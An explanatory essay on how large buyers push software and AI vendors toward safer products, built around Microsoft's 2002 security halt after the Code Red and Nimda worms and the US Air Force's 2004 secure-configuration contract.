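# Enterprise and government buyers as pressure on software and AI vendor safety

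## How does a buyer put pressure on a vendor?

Companies and government agencies buy much of their software, and a growing amount of artificial intelligence (AI), from outside vendors. Procurement, the process of choosing, contracting for and paying for goods and services, is mostly about price and features, but a large buyer can also use it to get a safer product. The buyer can switch to a competitor, complain, write terms into the contract, refuse to buy anything without a certificate, or take advice from an intermediary whose good opinion the vendor needs. Customers may have pushed Microsoft into its 2002 security overhaul in some of these ways, and companies and governments are now trying them on AI developers.

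A press release from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, describes customers who demand security as "the market signal" that can change how suppliers behave. The strength of that signal depends on what the vendor stands to lose and whether the buyer can tell a safe product from an unsafe one.

### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman named the first two levers, exit and voice, in a 1970 book. Exit means switching to another supplier. Voice means staying, at least for now, and trying to get the supplier to improve. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an article with the same title as the book, Hirschman (1974) compared what the supplier learns from each. It learns little from exit, whereas a customer who complains can say what is wrong. If a company moves its email to another provider after a break-in, the old provider sees a closed account and has to guess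 why. It may not even notice the loss if its competitors are equally poor, because their unhappy customers replace the ones it loses.

Hirschman expected safety faults in particular to bring out voice. He thought people would stop buying an ugly car but that a dangerous one would provoke protest, because safety is a matter of public interest and some people find campaigning for it worthwhile in itself. The same article gives a more mundane reason why companies complain before they leave. A firm that buys a specialised input spends time and money teaching the supplier what it needs, and would have to do so again with a new one.

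A customer is locked in when switching vendors would cost so much that nobody believes its threat to leave. Ross Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, which applied economics to computer security, explains why software is prone to lock-in. A program becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first copy is expensive to produce but later copies cost almost nothing, and customers build their files, add-ons and staff training around whatever they chose first. Anderson cites a result from network economics that the value of a vendor's customer base should equal the customers' total cost of switching to a competitor. A vendor therefore has good reason to keep that cost high, for example by making its systems incompatible with everyone else's.

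Cloud computing, in which customers rent processing and storage from a provider, is a well-documented example of how hard it can be to switch vendors. The *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), by Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, found that less than 1% of customers switch provider in a year. It also found "egress fees" for moving data out, services that do not match between providers, and staff whose skills do not transfer, so contentment may not fully explain the low rate. The CMA found too that Microsoft and Amazon had earned well above their cost of capital for years. The *Cloud services market study final report*, by the British communications regulator, Ofcom, had already raised concerns about customers' ability to "credibly threaten to switch away". According to *UK Competition and Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments*, by the law firm Steptoe, Amazon and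 Microsoft agreed to act on egress fees and on making their services work with others', changes that customers had not won on their own, and the CMA held off a further investigation.

Because exit is so expensive, large buyers rely on voice, pressing their vendors to change. In *An open letter to third-party suppliers*, published in April 2025, JPMorganChase's security chief, Opet (2025), told the bank's software suppliers to give security at least as much priority as launching new products. Opet also asked for continuous evidence that their controls work, in place of annual compliance checks, but conceded that companies have "little choice" but to rely on a few leading providers. Pressing for change under those conditions fits the formal model in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017), which was tested on tweets to the major US airlines and in which voice is more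 likely to emerge in concentrated markets. Opet could also threaten measures short of exit. The bank had already cut off certain suppliers after break-ins, and Opet urged other companies to reject risky connections between outside services and their internal systems until something better is available.

### Contract terms, certificates and intermediaries

A buyer can oblige a vendor to meet security requirements by writing them into the contract. CISA and the FBI's *Secure by Demand Guide* (2024) advises software buyers to ask about security before choosing a product, put requirements into the contract, and keep checking after the purchase. Its questions include whether the manufacturer has eliminated default passwords, whether it will supply a list of the product's third-party components, and whether a cloud provider keeps security logs for at least six months and provides them at no extra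 charge.

A buyer can check for a log much more easily than it can check whether the code behind it is sound. The seller knows far more about quality than the buyer can find out, which economists call information asymmetry. The classic account is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), "lemon" being American slang for a bad car. In Anderson's version, a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer with an even chance of getting either will pay $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons come to market. Buyers notice, and the price drops to $1,000.

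Akerlof showed that the market can disappear when quality varies continuously. Suppose the quality x of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But at a price p, only owners whose cars are worth p or less will sell. The cars on offer then have an average quality of p/2, so an average one is worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to the buyer. This is less than the price, whatever the price is, so nobody trades.

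Anderson used the argument to explain why bad security products drive out good ones. Suppose two vendors each sell a firewall, a program that filters network traffic, and one has spent heavily on testing. If customers cannot tell the difference, both firewalls sell for the same price, and the vendor that paid for testing does not recover the money.

The blog Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) reasonably objects that sellers of security know as little as buyers do, which makes security a market in "silver bullets". The post mentions a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. As the post admits, this doesn't settle whether sellers are ignorant too, because both accounts predict ignorant buyers. A buyer needs disclosure or a guarantee if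 the vendor knows how secure the product is, but if nobody knows, somebody has to test it first. Hirschman thought that voice was most useful when the supplier doesn't know the answer either, because the supplier then needs detailed reports of what went wrong.

Akerlof listed several institutions that help. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller. A brand name lets customers punish a seller by refusing to buy anything sold under that name. Anderson thought brands helped less in corporate purchasing, where managers often buy products they know are poor from big-name suppliers because nobody gets fired for it.

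A buyer can also insist on a licence or certificate before purchase, but its reliability depends heavily on who pays the examiner. Under the Orange Book, an early US government standard for secure computers, the government carried out the evaluations and relied on them itself. Under its successor, the Common Criteria, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory. Anderson argued that vendors shop around for the most lenient laboratory, and reported that the scheme had not proved satisfactory in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had worked on. Failures are to be expected in disputed cases, so this is weak evidence of how often certificates mislead, but the vendor's incentive to choose a lenient laboratory is clear. A certificate may also cover the wrong thing. CISA and the FBI point out that most of the compliance standards buyers use cover how a vendor protects its own offices and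 networks, and relatively few cover the product.

Finally, buyers can put pressure on vendors through an intermediary. Akerlof's merchant makes a living by recognising good cars and vouching for them. An analyst firm such as Gartner, which companies pay for advice on what technology to buy, does something similar for software. It has power over vendors because one unfavourable recommendation can reach many customers at once. It also eases a problem Hirschman saw in voice, that everyone who would benefit from a complaint would prefer somebody else to make it. Akerlof warned that such institutions also concentrate power and can do harm themselves.

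### What the vendor stands to gain

All these levers work on the same calculation. Let C be the cost of a safety programme, R the revenue at risk, p₀ the probability of losing that revenue without the programme and p₁ the probability of losing it with the programme. Investment pays when

C < R × (p₀ − p₁)

In an invented example, a vendor with $2 billion of sales at risk is considering a $100 million security programme. It expects the programme to cut the chance of losing those sales from 12% to 7%. Five percentage points of $2 billion is $100 million, so the programme would break even. With a six-point cut it would gain $20 million, and with a four-point cut it would lose $20 million.

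Revenue is a rough measure here, because a vendor that loses a customer also saves the cost of serving it. That cost is small for ordinary software but can be large for an AI service, which uses expensive computing on every request. If it consumed half of the revenue, the $2 billion would count as only $1 billion.

Lock-in shrinks the difference between the two probabilities. If only one in five of the customers who want to leave can do so, the probabilities become 2.4% and 1.4%, and the same $100 million of spending protects $20 million. Quality that buyers cannot verify also shrinks the difference. If everyone is free to leave but only half can tell that the product has improved, the other half behave as if nothing had changed. The average fall is then 2.5 percentage points, and the programme protects $50 million. With both obstacles, it protects $10 million. When quality is hard to see,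 the vendor will also do better to buy a cheap certificate or a good advertising campaign if that would reassure buyers just as well.

A mandatory certificate or contract term pushes the other way. For a buyer who will not sign without it, p₀ is 100%.

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused one of the largest IT outages on record. Everybody could see the failure, so buyers' difficulty in judging quality did not protect the vendor. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the company's gross retention fell by less than half a percentage point in the following quarter, to just over 97%. Gross retention is the share of existing customers' recurring revenue that a company keeps, excluding new purchases. CrowdStrike (2025) gave the same 97% for the financial year to January 2025, with recurring revenue of $4.24 billion. Half a percentage point of that revenue is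 about $20 million a year. The chief executive attributed the result to trust, but the cost of replacing software installed across a whole company would produce much the same figure, so retention cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

Customers who stayed added less spending than before. According to Latka, a business-data site that draws on the company's filings, net retention, which includes additional purchases by existing customers, fell from 119% to 112% over the year. On a starting base of roughly $3.4 billion, that drop amounts to about $240 million in lost growth. Some of the slowdown might have happened anyway, but the gap between $20 million and $240 million suggests that a locked-in customer still has leverage over its next purchase. The slowdown did not last. CrowdStrike (2026) reported recurring revenue of $5.84 billion at the end of July 2026, up 25% in a year,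 with both retention rates rising.

### Three meanings of "safety"

So far, the buyer who complained has also been the one harmed. This is true for two of the things buyers mean by "safety", the security of their own data and the reliability of the software they use. Opet's letter gives the example of an AI calendar assistant with access to company email, which attackers could exploit to get into the company if they compromised it. CrowdStrike's customers lost reliability for a time in July 2024.

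The remaining sense is harm to others, whether someone misuses the system or it misbehaves unprompted. Economists call harm to people who are neither buyer nor seller an externality. In October 2016 an attacker took over a huge number of internet-connected webcams and video recorders and used them to flood Dyn, a company that many websites depended on for their addresses. Twitter, Reddit and PayPal went down for most of a day. Schneier (2016), in *Testimony at the U.S. House of Representatives Joint Hearing*, told Congress that neither the devices' buyers nor their manufacturers had any reason to care, because the owners' cameras still worked and the manufacturers had moved on to newer models. Anderson and Moore compare insecure machines on a network to air pollution. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian as saying that a computer user might happily spend $100 on protection from attack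 but would hardly spend $1 to stop the same machine from attacking Amazon.

In the formula, R × (p₀ − p₁) is then close to zero, however large the buyer is. Schneier concluded that only regulation or legal liability would help. Anderson's survey of cash-machine fraud provides some evidence that liability matters. When a customer disputed a withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. The European banks grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security.

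Schneier's conclusion may be a little too strong for buyers who have a public purpose or a public reputation. Hirschman describes American universities in the early 1970s that used their votes as shareholders to press companies over pollution and racial discrimination, although neither harmed the universities themselves. A government agency or a prominent company might use its purchases to apply similar pressure, but it would have to want to and to know which kind of safety it was asking about.

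A bank that buys an AI model to answer its customers' letters will complain to the vendor if the letters leak or the model gives a wrong answer about an overdraft. But the bank loses nothing if a fraudster rents the same model to write to another bank's customers. The bank's safety review may well have followed the CISA and FBI guide, which has questions on passwords, logs and software flaws. A vendor could answer them all well without having done anything about the fraudster.

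## Did buyers push Microsoft into its security overhaul of 2002?

In early February 2002, Microsoft stopped developing Windows for about two months and had its engineers look for security flaws. Two worms had disrupted its customers' networks the previous summer and autumn, and Gartner had advised some of those customers to consider another web server. The US Air Force also threatened to take its business elsewhere, though the press reported this only in March, after the halt had begun. Customers' anger probably contributed to the halt, but the evidence that Gartner or the Air Force in particular was decisive is much weaker.

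### Code Red and Nimda

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Code Red appeared around 13 July 2001 and attacked Internet Information Server (IIS), Microsoft's software for running websites. According to CERT/CC (2001), a computer-security response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, an infected machine contacted other machines at random addresses. When it found an IIS server that had the indexing feature installed but lacked a certain patch, it sent more data than the software had reserved memory for, and the surplus ran as a program with complete control of the server. For the first 19 days of each month, infected machines looked for more servers to infect, and from the 20th to the 27th they flooded a single internet address with traffic.

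Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002) found in *Code-Red* that the worm infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours on 19 July. Microsoft had published the patch in June, but Lemos writes in *Slammed And Blasted A Decade Ago, Microsoft Got Serious About Security* that it made little difference because customers had neither the tools nor much incentive to install it.

Nimda followed on 18 September and could spread in more ways. CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2001-26 Nimda Worm* (2001) lists email, shared network folders, infected web pages, further flaws in IIS, and back doors left by an earlier worm, Code Red II. On some computers, previewing the email was enough to cause infection. CERT/CC advised that the only safe way to recover was to wipe the drives and reinstall everything.

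*Air Force seeks better security from Microsoft*, a USA Today article (Acohido, 2002), puts the damage from the two worms at an estimated $5 billion. Unlike the owners of the webcams used in the Dyn attack, a company infected with Nimda suffered too, because it had to rebuild its servers. Buyers therefore had a selfish reason to complain about flaws that also let their machines be used to attack others.

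### Gartner's advice and its critics

John Pescatore, Gartner's research director for internet security, responded to Nimda with a short note to clients. He recommended that "enterprises hit by both Code Red and Nimda immediately investigate alternatives to IIS" (quoted in Bekker, *Gartner*). The alternatives included Apache, which is free and open-source, and iPlanet, from Sun and Netscape. Press reports turned this advice to investigate into advice to switch. eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS* reported that companies hit by both worms should quit using IIS immediately, and The Register told readers in a headline to ditch it now.

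Pescatore argued that IIS had a high total cost of ownership, meaning the cost of running a product as well as buying it. Microsoft was issuing security patches for it "almost weekly", and a business had to install every one on every server. IIS also attracted attention from hackers. Pescatore compared it to a Fiat, a car to avoid unless you are prepared for frequent repairs. The same reasoning explains the condition about both worms. Code Red had been on the national news, so a firm that Nimda then infected had shown that it could not keep up with the patches.

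Gartner expected attacks to continue until Microsoft released a "completely rewritten, thoroughly and publicly tested" version of IIS, and it did not expect that release before the end of 2002. According to The Register's *Ditch Microsoft IIS now, says Gartner*, Gartner also advised waiting to buy .NET products that depended on IIS. .NET was Microsoft's new set of tools for building programs and web services, and much of the company's strategy rested on it. The Register thought Gartner had "enormous clout at board level", which system administrators with the same complaints had lacked for years.

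Microsoft spokesman Jim Desler told eWeek that Gartner's recommendation was extreme and would be expensive to follow, and that Nimda had not hurt companies with all the patches installed. Security consultant Greg Saoutine objected in Redmond Magazine's *Gartner IIS Analysis Off-Target, Say Some Experts* that Gartner had generalised from two incidents and had not shown that Apache or iPlanet would be safer. He thought attackers favoured IIS because teenagers could find and use the tools to attack it. Another consultant, who spoke to the magazine anonymously, suspected that Gartner just wanted to turn the market against Microsoft. A ZDNet commentary, excerpted in Linux Today's *ZDNet*, blamed the break-ins on a lack of training and resources and complained that Gartner had ignored what customers had invested in IIS.

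Pescatore had already conceded that competing servers also had breaches and patches, but he rated their records as much better and noted that far fewer people were writing worms for them. A customer choosing a server has little reason to care whether attackers prefer IIS because it is weak or because it is common, at least until so many customers move that the attackers follow. As for Desler's point about patches, the labour of installing them was the cost Pescatore was counting. Microsoft more or less accepted this view within weeks. Buckley, a technology journalist, quotes Brian Valentine, the head of the Windows division, calling the company's update system "too cumbersome, too time-consuming, too hard".

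The objection about training is stronger. J.S. Wurzler, an insurance underwriter, had begun charging clients who used IIS up to 15% more before Code Red appeared. eWeek reports that Wurzler had surveyed more than 400 companies and found that administrators of open-source systems tended to be better trained and to stay longer in their jobs. Apache's good record may therefore have been partly due to its administrators, and a firm that switched to Apache with the same overworked staff would have gained less than it hoped. Wurzler offered a discount to clients who could prove that they kept their Microsoft servers patched, which seems to address the problem more directly than changing software. Other insurers did not follow. Chubb, a much larger insurer, told eWeek that it considered a company's whole approach to security.

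### From customer calls to a halt in development

Microsoft first helped customers secure what they already had. According to *Get Secure, Stay Secure* (Cherry, 2001), a report for the independent analyst firm Directions on Microsoft, the Windows division reviewed its security tools and held conference calls with key customers around the world in the last week of September and the first week of October. Microsoft then announced the Strategic Technology Protection Program and released tools under it for locking down IIS, checking a computer's settings and distributing patches inside a company. Valentine promised not to rest until customers had what they needed to "get secure and stay secure".

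Cherry saw this as a change of position, since Microsoft had previously seemed to hold that it was merely a larger target than its competitors, with no greater duty to improve. Buckley thought the programme was partly meant to discourage customers from leaving. Pescatore called it too little, too late.

The idea of pausing development came from Microsoft's engineers. Michael Howard, who was teaching product teams to write safer code, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that the .NET security team asked him in October 2001 to look at some flaws it had found. The flaws were interesting enough that .NET paused development to train everybody and search for more. Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance, told David Stevenson of *CODE Magazine* in September 2002 that the pause ran through November and December and involved between one and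 two thousand people. He said his group liked the result, drew up a similar plan for Windows in December, and got approval "up through pretty senior levels" that month.

In the same month, Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman and chief software architect, and gave him a copy of his new book on the subject. Gates emailed the following Monday to say he had read and loved it. Meanwhile, Craig Mundie, an executive who reported to Gates, had been working on a company-wide programme covering security, privacy, reliability and business practices.

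Gates announced that programme to all employees on 15 January 2002 in a memo headed "Trustworthy computing", which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed in full. He told them to choose security whenever it conflicted with a new feature. He wrote that making .NET trustworthy had become more important than anything else the company was doing, because otherwise "people simply won't be willing -- or able" to use the rest of its work. The programme was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, thought it more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the top of the company.

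In the last week of January, about four people trained 8,500 Windows staff in ten sessions. From 1 February, all of them worked on security. They modelled how an attacker might approach each part of Windows, reviewed code, tried attacks and looked for features they could turn off or run with fewer privileges. A developer had to sign off every file.

Accounts differ on how many engineers stopped their normal work, but the best-supported figure is more than 8,500. Gates gave customers that figure in July 2002, according to Olavsrud (2002) in *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*, and it agrees with Lipner's training figure and his estimate of close to 9,000 people in Windows. Acohido gave 7,000 in March 2002, but a slide in USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002): "Trustworthy Computing* shows that this number goes back to a New York Times article of 17 January, before the halt, so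 it was presumably a plan. Microsoft (2003) later reported more than 11,000 engineers over 10 weeks, without explaining the increase.

Gates also said that the company had planned for the work to take 30 days, but that it took nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million. Divided among 8,500 engineers, $100 million is about $12,000 each for two months, or $70,000 a year. So the figure probably covers little beyond their pay and leaves out whatever Microsoft lost by shipping late. An eWeek timeline shows that Microsoft delayed its next server system, .NET Server, in March.

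That system went on sale in April 2003 as Windows Server 2003. Microsoft had switched off more than 20 services by default or reduced their privileges. IIS was among those switched off, and Microsoft had also "completely redesigned" it, much as Gartner had demanded. Gartner may not have prompted the redesign, though. *Rewritten IIS Anchors Windows .NET Server* (Cherry, 2002) was already describing the new version in June 2002, nine months after Pescatore's note, and work on it may well have begun before the note. A later edition of the report, Directions on Microsoft's *Appendix* (2002), lists support for .NET first among the reasons for the redesign.

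### The Air Force's warning

John Gilligan became chief information officer of the US Air Force in November 2001, controlling a $6 billion annual technology budget. In the interview Acohido published in March 2002, Gilligan disclosed that he had met senior Microsoft executives and told them the Air Force was "raising the bar on our level of expectation" for secure software. He said it could not remain so exposed, and "those who give us better solutions, that's where we're going to put our business". Acohido described this as a warning to improve dramatically or risk losing the Air Force as a customer.

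Gilligan had given a similar message to Cisco, which makes network equipment, and to a handful of industry forums. He had discussed security most often with Microsoft because it was the Air Force's biggest supplier and he wanted it to set an example. He thought software makers had historically sold products of "relatively low-level quality," assuming customers would tolerate later fixes. He did not expect a new policy alone to solve the problem, because companies would have to make "very specific and significant investments" in changing how they worked.

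Acohido presents the Gates memo as a reaction to "rising criticism from the Air Force and others", and quotes Lipner replying, "Message received." But the dates make it unlikely that Gilligan prompted the overhaul. The .NET team had found its flaws by October, before he took office, and the Windows plan was approved in December. Acohido doesn't date Gilligan's meetings with Microsoft, but to influence the decision, Gilligan would have had to make his case in his first few weeks in the job. He might have done so, since he had been chief information officer at the Energy Department and already knew the problem.

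It is also unclear how easily the Air Force could have left Microsoft. Its email ran on Microsoft Exchange. Michael Erbschloe, an analyst at the research firm Computer Economics, told Acohido that the military and the government had little choice but to pressure Microsoft and other suppliers. Gilligan's remarks about investment make most sense as an attempt to hold Microsoft to a promise it had already made. The Air Force got more specific in 2004, when it wrote security settings into its Microsoft contract.

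### Did customers leave IIS?

The case for buyer pressure would be simple if customers had left IIS in large numbers. Netcraft, a British internet research company, contacts millions of websites every month and records which server software they use. Its count of all sites includes domains with almost no content, but its count of active sites excludes most of them.

| Survey | Microsoft, all sites | Microsoft, active sites | Apache, active sites |
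|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | 27.46% | 30.00% | 60.86% |
| October 2001 | 28.99% | 28.49% | 61.36% |
| November 2001 | 29.74% | 26.40% | 61.88% |
| December 2001 | 30.75% | 26.62% | 63.34% |
| January 2002 | 30.25% | 26.07% | 63.69% |

Microsoft's share of all sites rose by almost three percentage points in the four months after Gartner's note, while its share of active sites fell by almost four. One could argue from these figures either that customers ignored Gartner or that they followed its recommendation. Baseline (2002) used the total count and concluded that users had "shunned expert advice".

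Both movements came largely from a few companies that host huge numbers of small sites. Netcraft (2001) attributed the rise in the total count mainly to hosts such as Namezero and Network Solutions. *October 2001 Netcraft Web Server Survey* (Prettejohn, 2001) attributed most of that month's fall in active sites to Homestead, a host that had cut off many of its free users until they paid. Netcraft (2001) gave the same explanation for November. By October 2002 Microsoft had 28.89% of all sites, according to InternetNews (2002), almost exactly the same share as a year earlier.

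Netcraft also counted sites that changed server, a more relevant measure. Prettejohn reported that 131,417 sites had moved off IIS in the October survey, mostly to Apache. They included the websites of the National Basketball Association and the bookseller Fatbrain. That is about 1.5% of Microsoft's sites in roughly a month, more than the share of British cloud customers who switch in a year. Moving a website was evidently much easier than moving all of a company's computing. Redmond Channel Partner's *Netcraft on IIS* (2001) connected the moves with growing concern about security, which competitors tried to exploit. Sun and Netscape, for instance, cut the price of iPlanet for IIS users. But Prettejohn gave no figure for an ordinary month for comparison, and some sites moved to IIS, including the British royal family's, which switched from Linux that autumn.

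Earlier figures give a better idea of how customers reacted to the worms. Computerworld New Zealand's *Survey* reported that about 150,000 IIS sites on 80,000 internet addresses disappeared after Code Red II, and that only about 2,000 of the addresses came back with a competitor's server. Netcraft thought most owners had taken the sites down or blocked outside access to them. MCPmag's *Netcraft* (2001) ran the results under the heading "No Flight from IIS Yet".

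Many owners who stayed with IIS finally installed the patches. Each month Netcraft tested a sample of IIS sites that handled encrypted transactions. The share with known holes peaked at over 60% in June 2001 and fell sharply after Code Red and the release of a patch that fixed several problems at once. In October about one in ten still had a back door that let outsiders run commands.

So there was no mass departure for Microsoft to react to. Its managers approved the halt in a month when its share of all sites was the highest of the autumn, though they could still have feared that customers would leave later. Netcraft's figures also leave out servers inside company networks and don't show how much each customer was worth.

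### What changed Microsoft's mind

Microsoft's short history *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) credits Code Red, Nimda and other attacks with leading Gates to send the memo. Christopher Budd, who joined the company's security response team in April 2001, gave his account in BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012). The team was part of the Windows Server marketing organisation. Product groups resisted fixing flaws so often that Budd and his colleagues kept a list of their excuses, including that nobody had found the flaw so far and nobody would. Code Red and Nimda pushed the team to breaking point, and the memo, which surprised Budd, ended the resistance. Budd agrees with the sceptics that the memo also served to blunt criticism.

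But the damage from the worms can't be the whole explanation, and something else had changed by the end of 2001. Acohido's article puts the cost of the Love Bug, an email virus that spread through the Air Force's mail system in 2000, at $8 billion, compared with $5 billion for Code Red and Nimda together. Estimates like these are very rough, but the Love Bug was plainly a disaster for Microsoft's customers, and yet Lemos describes the company's response to it and similar viruses as "Band Aids".

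One difference was the terrorist attacks of 11 September, which both Gates and Lipner say made people more anxious about infrastructure. Another was that the worms had spread through a product with a free and popular competitor. A third was that .NET was about to go on sale.

If Microsoft overhauled its security to protect its .NET strategy, it was still responding to buyers. In January 2002 only about 1,500 websites were using .NET, according to the *January 2002 Netcraft Web Server Survey* (Prettejohn, 2002), so hardly any customers were locked into it. They could decline it far more easily than they could replace Windows. CrowdStrike's customers made a similar distinction in 2024, when most stayed but bought less. Gates worried in the memo about companies that were slow to do business online because "today's platforms don't make the grade", and the Gartner note had advised clients to wait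 before buying some .NET products. If Gates thought that $10 billion of future sales depended on .NET, the $100 million halt would have paid for itself by reducing the chance of losing those sales by one percentage point.

Competition from Apache and Linux is also hard to separate from buyer pressure, because buyers can only threaten to leave if they have an alternative. Competition probably had a modest influence. Apache's share of active sites rose by less than three points over the period, and none of Microsoft's insiders gives competition much weight, although Howard says the worms led some customers to rethink their use of IIS.

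Microsoft was also trying to settle a federal antitrust case in late 2001, and might have wanted to look like a more responsible company. The only hint of this is that Mundie's four themes included "business practices". Gates does not mention the case in his memo, which is unsurprising because the memo was bound to leak. But Howard, Lipner and Budd do not mention it in these accounts either, and they had less reason for caution by then. Placating regulators would also be an odd reason to have 8,500 people check Windows file by file.

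The worms did cost Microsoft something directly. Lemos writes that Nimda was hard to remove, which led to more and longer support calls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software*, which summarises Microsoft's oral history of its security work, says the company bused engineers to its call centre to help with the volume. But Lemos places what seems to be the same episode after the Blaster worm of August 2003, too late to have prompted the halt. Most of the cost in 2001 must have fallen on customers, and it became Microsoft's problem mainly because they complained and might stop buying.

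Lipner's recollections support this reading. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, he said of Code Red, Nimda and the worms that followed that there had been "a lot of embarrassment and a lot of customer upset", and that people at Microsoft took pride in their work and were "very business-oriented". He doesn't say whether pride or business counted for more, and a security director has reason to tell journalists that the company listens to its customers. His account of how the halt got approved is less flattering and so more believable. As he took the plan up the hierarchy, "nobody had ever said yes, but nobody had ever said no", and then work on Windows was stopping. In *Steve Lipner of SAFECODE on Supply Chain Security* (Roberts, 2022), he added that the security initiative had first come out of the product groups.

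This evidence suggests that engineers supplied the plan, and that the worms and angry customers made managers willing to accept it. Gartner's influence is clearest in the earlier protection programme, which Microsoft announced about two weeks after Pescatore's note. Cherry names both the note and the worms as reasons the company had to act. The programme is also linked to the halt, because Lipner told Stevenson that it was a short-term response and that his colleagues then asked how they could "get ahead of this". But even without Gartner, Microsoft would have had two worms, upset customers and a .NET launch to protect, so I suspect the result would have been similar.

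The pressure did not reach every product equally. On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm spread through SQL Server, Microsoft's database software, using a flaw for which the company had released a patch six months before. Cherry (2003), in *Slammer Worm*, compared Slammer's effect on the database team to Code Red's on the Windows team, and worried that each product group might need a crisis of its own. The comparison is a little unfair, as Lipner says that the SQL Server developers had held their own security halt in 2002. But after Slammer they put the next version on hold and reviewed the old code as well. According to the researcher who had reported the Slammer flaw, nobody found a major flaw in the new version until more than three years after its release. In July 2004 Microsoft made its new security process mandatory for nearly all its products.

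## What happened when the Air Force wrote security into its Microsoft contract?

John Gilligan warned Microsoft that the Air Force might take its business elsewhere, then signed a six-year deal with the company in 2004. Microsoft agreed to supply Windows in a secure configuration, a fixed set of settings chosen to give attackers fewer ways in, and to test its patches against those settings. The Air Force went on to install urgent patches in days instead of about two months. But its copies of Windows still had the same flaws in the code as everyone else's.

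### The complaint

Gilligan told SC Media that the Air Force had been spending more on patching its systems than on the software itself, and that he had called Microsoft's business model "a little out of whack". He would rather have spent the money on better software. He gave no breakdown, but the claim is easy to believe. The eventual contract cost about $85 million a year, and about 50,000 people looked after the Air Force's networks and computers, according to Lopez in *New agreement will strengthen network security*, the service's own announcement. If each person cost $50,000 a year, which is probably a low guess, an hour and a half of patching per person each week would have cost more than the contract.

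The other half of the complaint came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which tested military networks every year by breaking into them. In Nextgov's *Misconfigured software poses significant security challenges* (2011), Gilligan recalled that the NSA broke into every service's networks in either 30 or 45 seconds. After the second round of tests, he asked the NSA's lead analyst for advice. The analyst told him that attackers had exploited misconfigured software in about 80% of the real attacks the NSA had been sent to clean up.

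*Microsoft Offers Secure Windows … But Only to the Government* (Zetter, 2009) puts the figure for the testers' own break-ins at more than two-thirds. Some programs had arrived with insecure features switched on, and administrators had never switched them off. Other computers had been safe until they crashed and somebody reinstalled the original software without its patches. A third figure, 85%, covers configuration and patching problems together. It appears in Nextgov's *Lessons From A Software Revolution*, a column by a colleague of Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The three figures measure different things, and at least two come from memory, but they all imply that most intruders used weaknesses the Air Force could have fixed itself.

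### The deal

Accounts differ on how willing Microsoft was. Zetter writes that it agreed quickly once the Air Force met its chief executive, Steve Ballmer. According to the column, Microsoft's Washington staff had first fought the idea for nearly three years, telling Paller that government shouldn't tell industry how to make systems secure. The outright resistance was probably shorter, because three years is roughly the whole time between Gilligan's first complaint and the contract, and SC Media dates the talks with Ballmer to the summer of 2003.

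When Gilligan complained to Ballmer, he could also offer him a very large sale. The Air Force was about to renegotiate its Microsoft contracts and could combine them into one, with consulting work attached. Paller said in *Microsoft, Dell Snag Air Force Deal* (Fisher, 2004) that the combined deal gave Microsoft an incentive to keep the systems secure after delivery. The deal also committed the Air Force to Microsoft for years, so the Air Force was not threatening to leave.

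The deal replaced 38 software contracts and nine support contracts with two agreements covering about 525,000 computers. (Route Fifty's *Microsoft pact with Air Force could be model for DOD* counts seven support contracts.) It was worth up to about $500 million over six years. Dell supplied the licences and Microsoft's consultants the services. iTnews' *Air Force consolidates Microsoft contracts to improve security* reported that thousands of configurations would be replaced by three, based on benchmarks from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes recommended settings. The Air Force planned to refuse network access to any computer that did not comply.

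Officials expected to save more than $100 million over the life of the contract, which Lopez attributes to buying for the whole service under one licence. Route Fifty's *Services demand security in enterprise deals* reports that the Army had already signed a similar six-year Microsoft deal in 2003, worth $471 million and without the support services. The $100 million is therefore mostly evidence that bulk buying is cheaper. The Nextgov column reports a saving of $100 million *a year* on testing and administration, which may be a separate benefit or a misreporting of the same figure.

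The elements of the deal that Fisher lists are standard configurations, timely patches, vulnerability management and help making systems work together. Fisher mentions no limit on the number of flaws in Windows and no compensation for the damage they caused. Gilligan's claim that the deal marked a move from "buyer beware" to holding manufacturers accountable therefore seems too generous.

### Why one configuration is faster to patch

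Administrators test a patch before installing it because other software may depend on the code it replaces. Before the new Microsoft contract, Air Force software was set up differently under each contract and at each base, so a patch that worked on one computer might break another. After testing, technicians in most places installed the patch on one machine at a time.

Administrators who installed an urgent patch could also undo their own security settings. Paller explained in Nextgov's *DOE pioneers strategy for secure software* (2003) that such patches are often written for software that still has its original settings, and restore those settings to make sure. An administrator who had switched off a risky feature might find it on again.

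Under the new arrangement, Microsoft tested each patch on the Air Force's configurations before releasing it. The Air Force then decided centrally whether to install it, and sent approved patches over the network to every computer. The computers had to stay alike for this to keep working. According to *Air Force Progress in Implementing Standard Desktop Configurations* (Heitkamp, 2007), ordinary users lost the administrator rights that would have let them change the settings, and the network reapplied the settings at each login and every 90 minutes.

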